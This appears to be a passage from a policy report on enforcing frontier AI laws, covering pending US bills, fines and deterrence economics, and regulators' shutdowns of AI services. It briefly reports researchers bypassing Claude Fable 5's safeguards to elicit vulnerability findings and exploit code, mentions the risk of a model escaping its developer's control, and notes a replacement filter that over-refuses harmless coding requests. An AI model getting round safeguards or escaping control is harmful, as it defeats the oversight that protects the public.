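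The White House has relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord. It commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

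A promise that isn't legally binding can still have some force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force, the White House body that oversees the accord, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company that missed the deadline would break no law, but it would risk its relationship with a government that is also a large customer. If it had publicly claimed to be complying, the FTC might call that claim deceptive. The agency would have to show that the claim was specific enough to be false and that it mattered to customers, which is difficult when the commitments are broad.

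Hashim and colleagues write that a proposed federal licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to approving releases. If so, the government already has more influence over releases than it has by statute. But without a statute, a developer cannot easily appeal against informal disapproval, and the government cannot penalise a developer that ignores it.

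### Who would decide to block a model?

The federal proposals differ most in who must act before a model reaches the public. At the strict end, developers would need permission under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would permanently prohibit AI systems that outperform humans at most intellectual tasks and temporarily halt the development of certain advanced models. A new federal department would authorise the development of other advanced models and approve them before deployment.

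The bill's sanctions are the harshest of any proposal, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Company decision-makers who recklessly violate the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. The department could also order a dangerous system to be modified, disconnected from the internet or disabled. The bill remains in committee.

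Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, through a new regulator in the Department of Commerce. China already requires such approval for public AI services. Two other proposals, the SAFE AI Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would also create a regulator in the department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues describe FRONTIER as the least prescriptive of the three. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, was still a discussion draft in early December.

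A Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) relays these terms from Reuters' sources in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. When she wrote in mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

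Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to persuade a federal judge before it could suspend a model. Only the Department of Commerce could bring such a case, and only in Washington, D.C. All other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend the model. Commerce would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

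The case for involving a judge first is that a wrongful block could make a developer lose its lead over competitors and deprive customers of a safe product. An official could also misuse the power against a company the government dislikes. Anthropic has an interest in these protections because the bill would apply to it, but they would protect its rivals equally.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to prove a serious risk without the results of the test that Larkfield skipped. The draft partly compensates by requiring outside evaluators to review models regularly and to report imminent dangers within 72 hours. But if the evaluators had not yet examined the new model, Larkfield could keep selling it. Under a licensing system, the regulator could refuse approval because the test result was missing.

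A bill from Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim would reportedly impose a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Larkfield's six-week delay would cost it up to $10.5 million. That is ten times New York's current maximum for a first violation and a quarter of what RAISE Act 2.0 would allow.

### Will federal law override the states?

Congress can preempt state laws, meaning replace them with a federal one. In June 2026 Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Senate draft would also override state laws, and Anthropic's would displace some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

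The argument for an override is that a developer releases the same model in every state and shouldn't have to follow different rules in each. California and New York set different deadlines for reporting the same incident. Mondaq notes that the Trump administration has favoured comprehensive federal legislation for this reason. The objection is that if a federal statute had weaker sanctions, or its new regulator needed years to begin work, an override would remove the only penalties available in the meantime. A three-year override passed now could suspend New York's and Illinois' laws before either state had brought a case.

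By December the politics had shifted. Hashim and colleagues report that none of SAFE AI, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act would override stronger state laws, although Trahan had co-written the June draft. The November elections partly explain the shift. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

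The new majorities don't guarantee a law. They take office in January 2027, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bill the old Congress has not passed. Most legislation needs 60 Senate votes to end debate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Trump could veto a bill that passes, and neither majority is large enough to override him on its own. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

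Illinois has already planned for a federal law that preserves a role for the states. Under the Illinois act, a developer can choose to comply with a federal standard instead of the state's if the Illinois agency finds the federal standard at least substantially equivalent on risk assessment, incident reporting and independent audits. A developer that makes this choice and fails to meet the federal standard violates the Illinois act. The company would follow one set of rules, and the state could still bring its own case over a breach if a federal regulator lacked the staff or the will to act. A federal law that barred all state enforcement would end this arrangement.

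### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, allows fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for companies that fail to tell users they are dealing with AI, fail to appoint a local representative when required, or ignore a government order to stop or correct a breach. A developer that neglects its safety duties would therefore face a fine only after disobeying such an order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

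Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no penalties. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then advise the companies involved, which have a duty to cooperate. Companies may well follow that advice, because ministry guidance reportedly carries weight in Japan. A foreign developer with few ties to Japanese ministries would have less reason to follow it.

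The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute, so only existing regulators can impose sanctions, each within its own field. The data-protection authority, for instance, can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for misusing personal data. It could fine Larkfield for mishandling its users' records, but no British law specifically requires Larkfield to run the biological-weapons test.

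## Are fines large enough to change what developers do?

The maximum fine for a frontier developer ranges from about $20,000 in South Korea to 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the EU. Whether a fine changes a company's behaviour depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule, how likely it is to be punished and how long it can put off paying. On plausible assumptions, the EU's maximum could deter many breaches, while the penalties in American state laws are too small to deter a large developer even if punishment were certain. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and Ireland's privacy regulator has collected almost none of the billions in fines it has imposed on technology companies.

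### The condition for deterrence

The standard economic account of punishment comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an article from 1968. Gary Becker, an American economist, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. He wrote the value they expect from an offence as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

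Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is how much the offender values a given sum.

A company that cares only about its average result values every dollar equally, so U drops out. If G is the gain from a breach and F is the fine, the expression becomes p × (G − F) + (1 − p) × G, which simplifies to G − pF. The company does better by complying when pF is greater than G.

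Becker's formula has no term for delay. A fine that arrives years later costs a company less, because it can invest the money in the meantime. Multiplying the fine by a discount factor, d, gives the full condition for deterrence:

p × d × F > G

If a company earns 8 percent a year on its money, a three-year delay makes d about 0.8.

The probability p is the company's own estimate of the chance that a breach will lead to a fine it has to pay. If the company sees a 50 percent chance that someone discovers the breach, a 70 percent chance that investigators then prove it, and a 70 percent chance that the fine then survives in court, p is about 25 percent.

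In this simple version, doubling p has the same effect as doubling the fine, but a legislature can raise a fine at no cost, while raising p requires more investigators. Becker saw that this creates political pressure to spend little on enforcement and to punish the few convicted offenders heavily. He also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe. Because AI laws cap the fine, a regulator that has reached the cap can increase deterrence only by catching more breaches or making companies pay sooner.

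### A worked example

Stonemere is an invented developer, much larger than Larkfield, with a yearly turnover of $60 billion. It would gain $200 million by skipping a six-week safety evaluation, which is about 3 percent of its turnover for six weeks. It puts the chance of punishment at 0.25 and expects to pay any fine after about three years, so d is 0.8. The fine would have to exceed $200 million ÷ (0.25 × 0.8), or $1 billion, for Stonemere to expect a loss from skipping the evaluation.

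| Sanction | Amount | Expected cost to Stonemere | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU maximum (3 percent of turnover) | $1.8 billion | $360 million | About 14 percent |
| A tenth of the EU maximum | $180 million | $36 million | Too small even if certain |
| $3 million a day for 30 days, as proposed in New York | $90 million | $18 million | Too small even if certain |
| $1 million under a state law | $1 million | $0.2 million | Too small even if certain |

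Only the EU maximum deters Stonemere. The three smaller sanctions would not deter it even if detection were certain, because each fine is less than the gain from the violation.

The result depends heavily on how much a developer gains by breaking the rule. With the same p and d, the EU maximum fine has an expected cost of 0.6 percent of a year's turnover, or about 5 percent of six weeks' revenue. A developer would still break the rule if it expected launching six weeks early to bring in more profit than that, which could easily happen if early customers stayed for years. A company that saves only the cost of a cheap document gains little, so even a modest fine could outweigh the saving.

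No one knows the true value of p for a frontier developer, because no authority has yet completed a case. The calculation also treats the company as a single person who thinks only about money. Many companies obey laws without making this calculation, and some would run the evaluation even if no law required it, so the formula matters most for companies that would do neither.

### A ceiling that lags behind growth

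The EU's ceiling depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which can be far below current revenue when a company is growing quickly. For example, Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4,585 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, which cites the prospectus (form S-1) that the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Three percent of that is about $138 million.

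Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that Anthropic's revenue was $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That is about $127 million a day, so a maximum fine based on 2025 would equal about 26 hours of revenue. It would equal almost 13 days of operating income, which was $974 million for the quarter. These figures could still change, because half-year and quarterly figures in a US prospectus are normally unaudited.

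Run rates are a poor guide to the maximum fine because the law counts revenue booked over the whole year, and a fast-growing company books most of that in the last few months. Anthropic's run rate was reportedly about $9 billion at the end of 2025, which would suggest a maximum of $270 million, nearly twice the correct amount. Kahawatungu notes that the prospectus leaves the current run rate blank.

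The maximum fine also depends on the date of the decision. In EU competition law, "the preceding business year" means the year before the authority decides, and courts would probably read the AI Act the same way. The ceiling for a fine imposed on Anthropic in December 2026 would therefore be based on 2025 revenue, and for one imposed in January 2027, on 2026 revenue. Anthropic booked $16,286 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, so waiting a month would raise the ceiling to $489 million even if the company had no revenue in the second half.

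For a company growing this quickly, the maximum fine rises the longer a case takes. But the Commission can't simply wait, because delay also lets the company continue, and a fine paid later costs it less in today's money. The growth may not last either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to have picked up again.

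In the prospectus, Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. For the first half of the year, that would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. Serving those customers wasn't necessarily illegal, since the rules they broke were Anthropic's own. But a developer that chose to check its customers less carefully could keep several times $138 million in revenue.

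### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Fines for skipping a test punish a company before anything has gone wrong. Making the company pay for the damage if a disaster happens can also encourage care, but a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company, and it has no financial reason to worry about losses beyond that point.

Economists call it the judgment-proof problem when someone can't pay for all the harm they could cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the potential liability as $30,000, because nobody can collect more. Shavell concluded that people and companies with too few assets take on activities that are too dangerous and spend too little on making them safe.

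Suppose an AI developer has assets of $147 billion, which Financial Express gives as Anthropic's total on 30 June 2026. As an invented example, suppose its model has a 2 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a $200 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would save society $1 billion on average. The developer can lose no more than its assets, so the safeguard would save it only $147 million on average. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer would not buy it.

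In the example, the developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell found that incentives are stronger under a negligence rule, where a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If proper care means buying the safeguard, the developer will buy it, because spending $200 million removes its entire expected liability of $294 million. A negligence rule therefore works for companies whose assets are somewhat smaller than the harm they could cause, but it also fails if the assets are small enough.

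Victims could not collect even $147 billion, because lenders and suppliers would also have claims. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. But the owners could lose more than the balance sheet shows. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in October, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. A disaster that destroyed the company would destroy that value, which gives shareholders a stronger reason to be careful even though victims could never collect the money.

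One remedy Shavell considered is to require a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude small companies that could pay for the expected harm, though not the worst case. Another is compulsory insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concluded that this tends to improve incentives if insurers can observe how careful a company is, and to weaken them if they can't. An AI insurer could easily confirm that a developer ran a test, but would find it harder to judge whether the testers had tried seriously to make the model misbehave.

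Safety regulation avoids part of the problem, because a company must take precautions whether or not it could pay for a disaster. A fine for breaking a safety rule only has to exceed what the company gains by breaking it, so Stonemere's fine would have to exceed $1 billion, not $1 trillion. But as Shavell points out, the regulator must know which precautions to require.

### When a fine becomes a price

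Becker's model implies that a small fine deters a little and a large one deters more. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, found a case in which a small fine made matters worse. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. For the first four weeks, researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres, chosen at random, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of more than ten minutes, while the other four changed nothing.

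Late arrivals at the six centres rose from an average of 8 a week before the fine to about 16 while it was in force. After the centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week, the number stayed high, at nearly 19. There was no such rise at the four comparison centres.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had worried about some unknown consequence of being late too often, such as losing the child's place, until the fine showed them that the worst outcome was a small payment. The fine may also have turned an embarrassing imposition on the teacher into a service they could buy. Either explanation could account for the lasting effect, since ending the fine didn't make parents forget what they had learned.

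Trillion-dollar companies may respond to fines differently from parents who are late to collect their children, and the study covered only ten day-care centres, a minor offence and a tiny fine. Gneezy and Rustichini say that a very large fine would probably have stopped the delays. Developers also know the maximum fine from the statute, so they would learn less from the first penalty than the parents did. But they don't yet know how much of the maximum a regulator will be willing to impose. If the Commission's first fine were small, companies could begin to budget for breaches as they do for legal fees. Employees who had argued for running a test because it was right might also lose the argument to colleagues who could now say how much skipping it would cost.

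A French town got the opposite result with a better-designed fine. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studied 32 municipal leisure centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began charging late parents in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell by almost 40 percent, from an average of 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had first consulted parents and explained how delays burdened staff. The fine increased with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

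The town introduced all of this together, so the study can't show which part worked. Still, the town's sanction resembles the AI Act's, since both use a fine that can increase with income and the length of the breach, with exclusion available if the fine isn't enough.

### What happened to earlier fines

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has produced the longest record of turnover-based fines on technology companies. European authorities imposed €7.1 billion in GDPR fines between May 2018, when the law took effect, and January 2026, including about €1.2 billion in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026). Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, imposed more than half of the total.

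Ireland's Data Protection Commission had collected about €20 million of the just over €4 billion in fines listed in its table *Fines*, last updated on 20 April 2026, or about 0.5%. Most of that money came from a single €17 million fine on Meta. Eleven other fines on Meta, TikTok, WhatsApp and another company, including Meta's record €1.2 billion fine, were still under appeal.

The regulator had more success collecting from smaller organisations, including €5,000 from a credit union and €1,500 from a charity. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reports that by January the regulator had collected only €125,000 of the €530 million in fines it imposed in 2025. The regulator's table shows a fine of the same amount, €125,000, on a public education body in Dublin.

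Irish law explains much of the gap. A fine isn't payable until a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection. The decisions were also slow. If the inquiry numbers in the table include the month each inquiry opened, as they appear to, WhatsApp's €225 million fine took 32 months to decide, TikTok's €530 million fine took 43 months, and a €251 million fine on Meta took more than six years. WhatsApp still hadn't paid in April 2026, over seven years after its inquiry opened. A seven-year delay would reduce Stonemere's d to about 0.58 and raise the fine needed to deter it from $1 billion to about $1.4 billion.

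Fines under the AI Act should be easier to collect, because challenging a fine in the EU's courts doesn't automatically suspend payment. A company that appeals must normally pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. Christoph adds that a single enforcer avoids the fragmentation across 27 national authorities that has slowed GDPR enforcement.

The European Commission took two years to issue its first fine under the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal content and other risks. In December 2025, it fined the social network X €120 million. Under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors and users, it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, 13 months after opening its investigations.

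Those two fines were large sums, but each was only about 0.15 percent of the company's worldwide revenue, compared with a legal maximum of 10 percent. At that rate, Stonemere would pay $90 million if fined, and its expected cost would be $18 million, compared with a gain of $200 million. Meta's record GDPR fine was closer to the maximum, at about 1 percent of its revenue out of a possible 4 percent. The expected cost of a fine therefore depends at least as much on how the Commission uses its discretion as on the 3 percent ceiling.

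It is too early to know whether fines under these newer laws will survive appeal, but older competition cases give mixed evidence. The courts upheld the Commission's €2.4 billion fine on Google for favouring its own shopping service, almost 14 years after the investigation began. But they annulled a €1.5 billion fine on Google over online advertising and a €1.06 billion fine on the chipmaker Intel. A developer with good lawyers would therefore assume it had a real chance of paying nothing, which lowers p.

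In the United States, Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019 was fast and large. The FTC accused the company of breaking a 2012 order about its users' privacy, and they settled about 16 months after the investigation became public. The payment equaled about 9 percent of Facebook's revenue the previous year. Yet its shares rose by nearly 2 percent on the day the press reported the figure, presumably because investors had feared something worse. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the new order that came with the settlement, which Meta disputed.

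### Did the companies change their conduct?

Nobody can count the breaches that companies decided against, so direct evidence of deterrence is scarce. It is easier to see how companies respond after a regulator rules against them. In late 2022 the Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million over its legal grounds for using personal data in advertising, and ordered it to comply with the law. Meta changed those grounds within months. The fine was still under appeal more than three years later, so paying it can't have caused the change.

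The Digital Markets Act cases followed a similar course. The Commission gave Apple 60 days to comply or face further, accumulating penalties, and Apple announced new terms for app developers at the deadline. Meta later agreed to offer European users a version of its services with less personalised advertising. These changes followed an order backed by the threat of accumulating penalties, which the Commission can't impose under the AI Act.

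Investigations may change behaviour even before a fine. Christoph writes that platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission began demanding information and publishing preliminary findings, although none of the early proceedings led to a fine within a year. This claim is plausible, but he gives no measurements to support it, and companies may have spent more on compliance without becoming safer.

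Even a small fine might deter a company that fears the publicity more than the payment. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 0.01 percent fall in Anthropic's value would cost its owners $150 million, more than the maximum fine on its 2025 turnover. Nolan reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one of them left over a safety scandal, the company could easily lose more than it would pay in a fine. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they thought the company had abandoned it.

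These pressures depend on what people learn from the sanction. A finding that a developer had hidden dangerous test results could drive away customers and staff, while a fine for a late document probably wouldn't. Investors may welcome a fine that ends a period of uncertainty, as Facebook's investors did. They have more reason to react if they expect the regulator to then bar the developer from a market, which could cost it far more than any fine.

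### Daily fines and personal penalties

A daily fine is most useful after a regulator has discovered a breach. At that point the chance of punishment is high and the company must decide whether to continue. The fine then only needs to exceed what the company gains from one more day of non-compliance. Stonemere's $200 million gain, spread over six weeks, is about $4.8 million a day. The $3 million a day proposed in New York for repeat violations would be too low to make Stonemere stop, as would the $1 million for a first violation.

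Setting the penalty as a percentage of turnover would avoid this problem. The Digital Markets Act allows daily payments of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover, which for Stonemere would be about $8 million a day. At that rate, running the evaluation would be cheaper than continuing to delay.

If the daily fine runs from the first day of a breach, it can also discourage companies from hiding the breach. With Stonemere's p and d, a repeat violation hidden for a year would have an expected cost of about $219 million, slightly more than its gain, if a court imposed the maximum of $3 million for every day.

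Personal penalties address a different weakness of company fines. The person who decides to skip a test may bear almost none of the fine. Imagine a Stonemere executive who owns 0.1 percent of the company's shares and will receive a $1 million bonus if the model launches on time. Her share of the EU's maximum fine would be $1.8 million, with an expected cost of $360,000. She does better by approving the release, even though the company does worse. By the time the Commission imposed the fine, she might have sold her shares and left.

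With the same p and d, a personal fine would need to exceed $5 million to change her decision. In practice the chance of punishment would probably be lower, because prosecutors usually have to show what an individual knew. The law would also have to stop the company from reimbursing her, or the fine would become another business expense.

Prison is harder than a fine to pass on to an employer. Shavell suggests that criminal liability can influence people when the threat of losing their assets is not enough, but notes that it is expensive for society to impose. Becker, writing about punishments in general, likewise notes that a fine transfers money, while imprisonment requires guards and buildings and takes the offender out of work. The threat of prison could also make capable people reluctant to take responsibility for safety, or lead them to put less in writing.

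New York's proposed certification rule is a milder form of personal responsibility. It resembles part of Facebook's 2019 settlement, which required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance with the privacy programme every quarter and exposed him to personal penalties for false statements. Certification can influence a release only if the person who signs has the authority to stop it. Stonemere's compliance manager could refuse to certify because a test was missing, but the model could still launch if somebody more senior had already set the date.

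## How can a regulator keep a model off the market?

A regulator can order a developer to stop supplying a model, refuse to let it launch, or make other companies block access to it. The AI Act relies on orders to the developer, while China requires approval before a public service opens. Since 2023, governments in Italy, Indonesia, Malaysia and the United States have each cut off a well-known AI service, usually for a few weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic obeyed the orders they received within about a day, but no government can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

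### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it, but doesn't define these measures. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and not for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system prevents further supply, while recalling it means returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it for existing users. The Act doesn't define restriction, which presumably covers milder steps, such as limiting a model to certain customers.

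If the Commission applied these meanings to Larkfield's untested model, a restriction might limit it to customers whose identity Larkfield had checked. A withdrawal would end new sales, and a recall would also cut off existing customers. The difference matters little if the model runs on Larkfield's own servers, because the company can refuse every request at once, but it matters much more if customers hold their own copies. The definition of recall refers only to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal purposes, so it is unclear whether a recall would cover a copy on a private laptop.

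The Commission can request any of these measures without first evaluating the model, but it may have to identify a breach. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce a provider's obligations. A provider that has met its obligations could cite this wording to argue that the Commission cannot remove a model just because it is dangerous. However, recitals guide courts' interpretation without binding them, and the article itself doesn't mention a breach.

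The Commission's emergency power to keep a model off the market is open to a different challenge, because the power comes from the implementing regulation, not from the Act. According to the Commission's text, that regulation rests on two provisions of the Act, which authorise detailed rules for evaluating models and imposing fines. A provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that lawmakers never granted. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it request the same result, and that the regulation only adds a faster procedure.

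The Commission can fine a provider that ignores an Article 93 request, but it cannot switch off the model directly. If Larkfield earned a quarter of its $2 billion revenue in the EU, the maximum fine of $60 million would equal about 44 days of its European sales. The Commission could fine Larkfield again if it kept selling the model. A court challenge wouldn't automatically suspend the request, so Larkfield would have to keep its model off the market during the case unless a judge ruled otherwise.

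National authorities have a more direct power over high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 83 of the EU AI Act covers formal failings like a missing registration or declaration of conformity. If the provider doesn't correct the problem in time, the authority itself restricts, prohibits, recalls or withdraws the system.

### Approval before release

Under the AI Act, a developer can release a model without permission, and the Commission must act if it wants the model removed. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can demand to evaluate a model before its release in the EU. But the Act doesn't require the developer to wait for the result.

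In China, most public chatbots can't launch until the regulator accepts a filing from the developer, so what the law calls a filing works as an approval. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing, and regulators treat most public chatbots as falling into this group. The developer applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which reviews the application and passes it to the national office. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

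A technical standard from February 2024 set out what the developer must test. It required a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The 5 percent limit stopped a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything.

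Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot tells its users, including about politics, so this process might not have caught Larkfield's missing biological-weapons test. But an approval system could require that test, and Larkfield would then gain no time by skipping it.

The Chinese rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A product that uses an already accepted model without modifying it goes through a lighter registration. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

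### Five shutdowns

| Service and place | Authority and legal basis | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data-protection authority, under the GDPR | 31 March to 28 April 2023 (four weeks) | OpenAI changed its privacy practices and reopened |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Data-protection authority, under the GDPR | From 30 January 2025, with no end date set | The company denied that European law applied to it |
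| Grok, Indonesia | Communications ministry, under its 2020 rules for online platforms | 10 January to 1 February 2026 (22 days) | The ministry restored access on conditions |
| Grok, Malaysia | Communications regulator, under a 1998 communications law | 11 to 23 January 2026 (12 days) | The regulator restored access after the company added safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5, worldwide | US Commerce Department, under export controls | 12 June to 1 July 2026 (about 18 days) | Anthropic added a safeguard and the government lifted the controls |

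These authorities relied on privacy, communications and export rules rather than laws written for frontier AI. Those rules affected what evidence the authorities needed and which parts of each service they could reach.

### The developer's website and programming interface

The quickest way to remove a hosted model from the market is for its developer to stop answering requests. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, brought this about indirectly in 2023 by ordering OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models, and no way of checking users' ages. OpenAI couldn't run ChatGPT in Italy without processing users' data, so it blocked access from the country. It restored access after publishing more about how it used data, adding an age check and giving Europeans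 a way to object to training on their data.

In December 2024 the Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later.

The US government caused a much larger shutdown in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and had given a few cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

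Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic says that less capable models could do the same, but it trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, so the public evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which wanted the order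 lifted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

The federal government thus took a commercial model off the market while Congress was still debating whether to create such a power. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute with a transparent and fair process. The order applied only to foreigners, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans.

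People can get around a block in a single country more easily than a worldwide shutdown. A virtual private network (VPN) routes a person's traffic through a server elsewhere, so they appear to the developer to be in another country. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) looked for signs that Italians did this during the ChatGPT ban. They used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened without the ban. Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on the first working day and averaged 21 points higher over the week, on a scale where the busiest day scores 100. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that disguises a user's location, rose by about a tenth, while use of ordinary Tor entry points barely changed.

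A search for a VPN doesn't prove that someone used one, and the researchers had no daily figures on VPN use. Many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on work devices, as Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) point out in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, so a national block may restrict companies more effectively than people at home.

### App stores

App stores can stop new downloads even if the developer doesn't cooperate. In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante then ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but people who had installed it could reportedly still use it,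 and the website remained reachable for some users.

In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app from 15 February to 28 April 2025 at the privacy regulator's request, but people could still use the website and the copies of the app they already had.

DeepSeek would have a weaker argument under the AI Act, which applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, according to The Next Web. But a company with no European staff or assets might ignore an order, and Article 93 gives the Commission no power over the app stores that distribute its product.

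Other EU laws also apply to app stores. On 2 December 2026, the EU began banning AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times (2026). The same day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevented the spread of "nudification" apps. The Commission has only demanded information so far, but this puts pressure on companies that are much easier to find than the apps' makers.

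### Cloud hosts and business customers

An exclusion order has to cover every route by which customers reach a model, and someone has to check that all of them are closed. Many customers use a model through a cloud company rather than through its developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable 5 on their cloud platforms. When the export controls ended, Anthropic restored its own services first and said it would re-enable the three platforms as quickly as possible.

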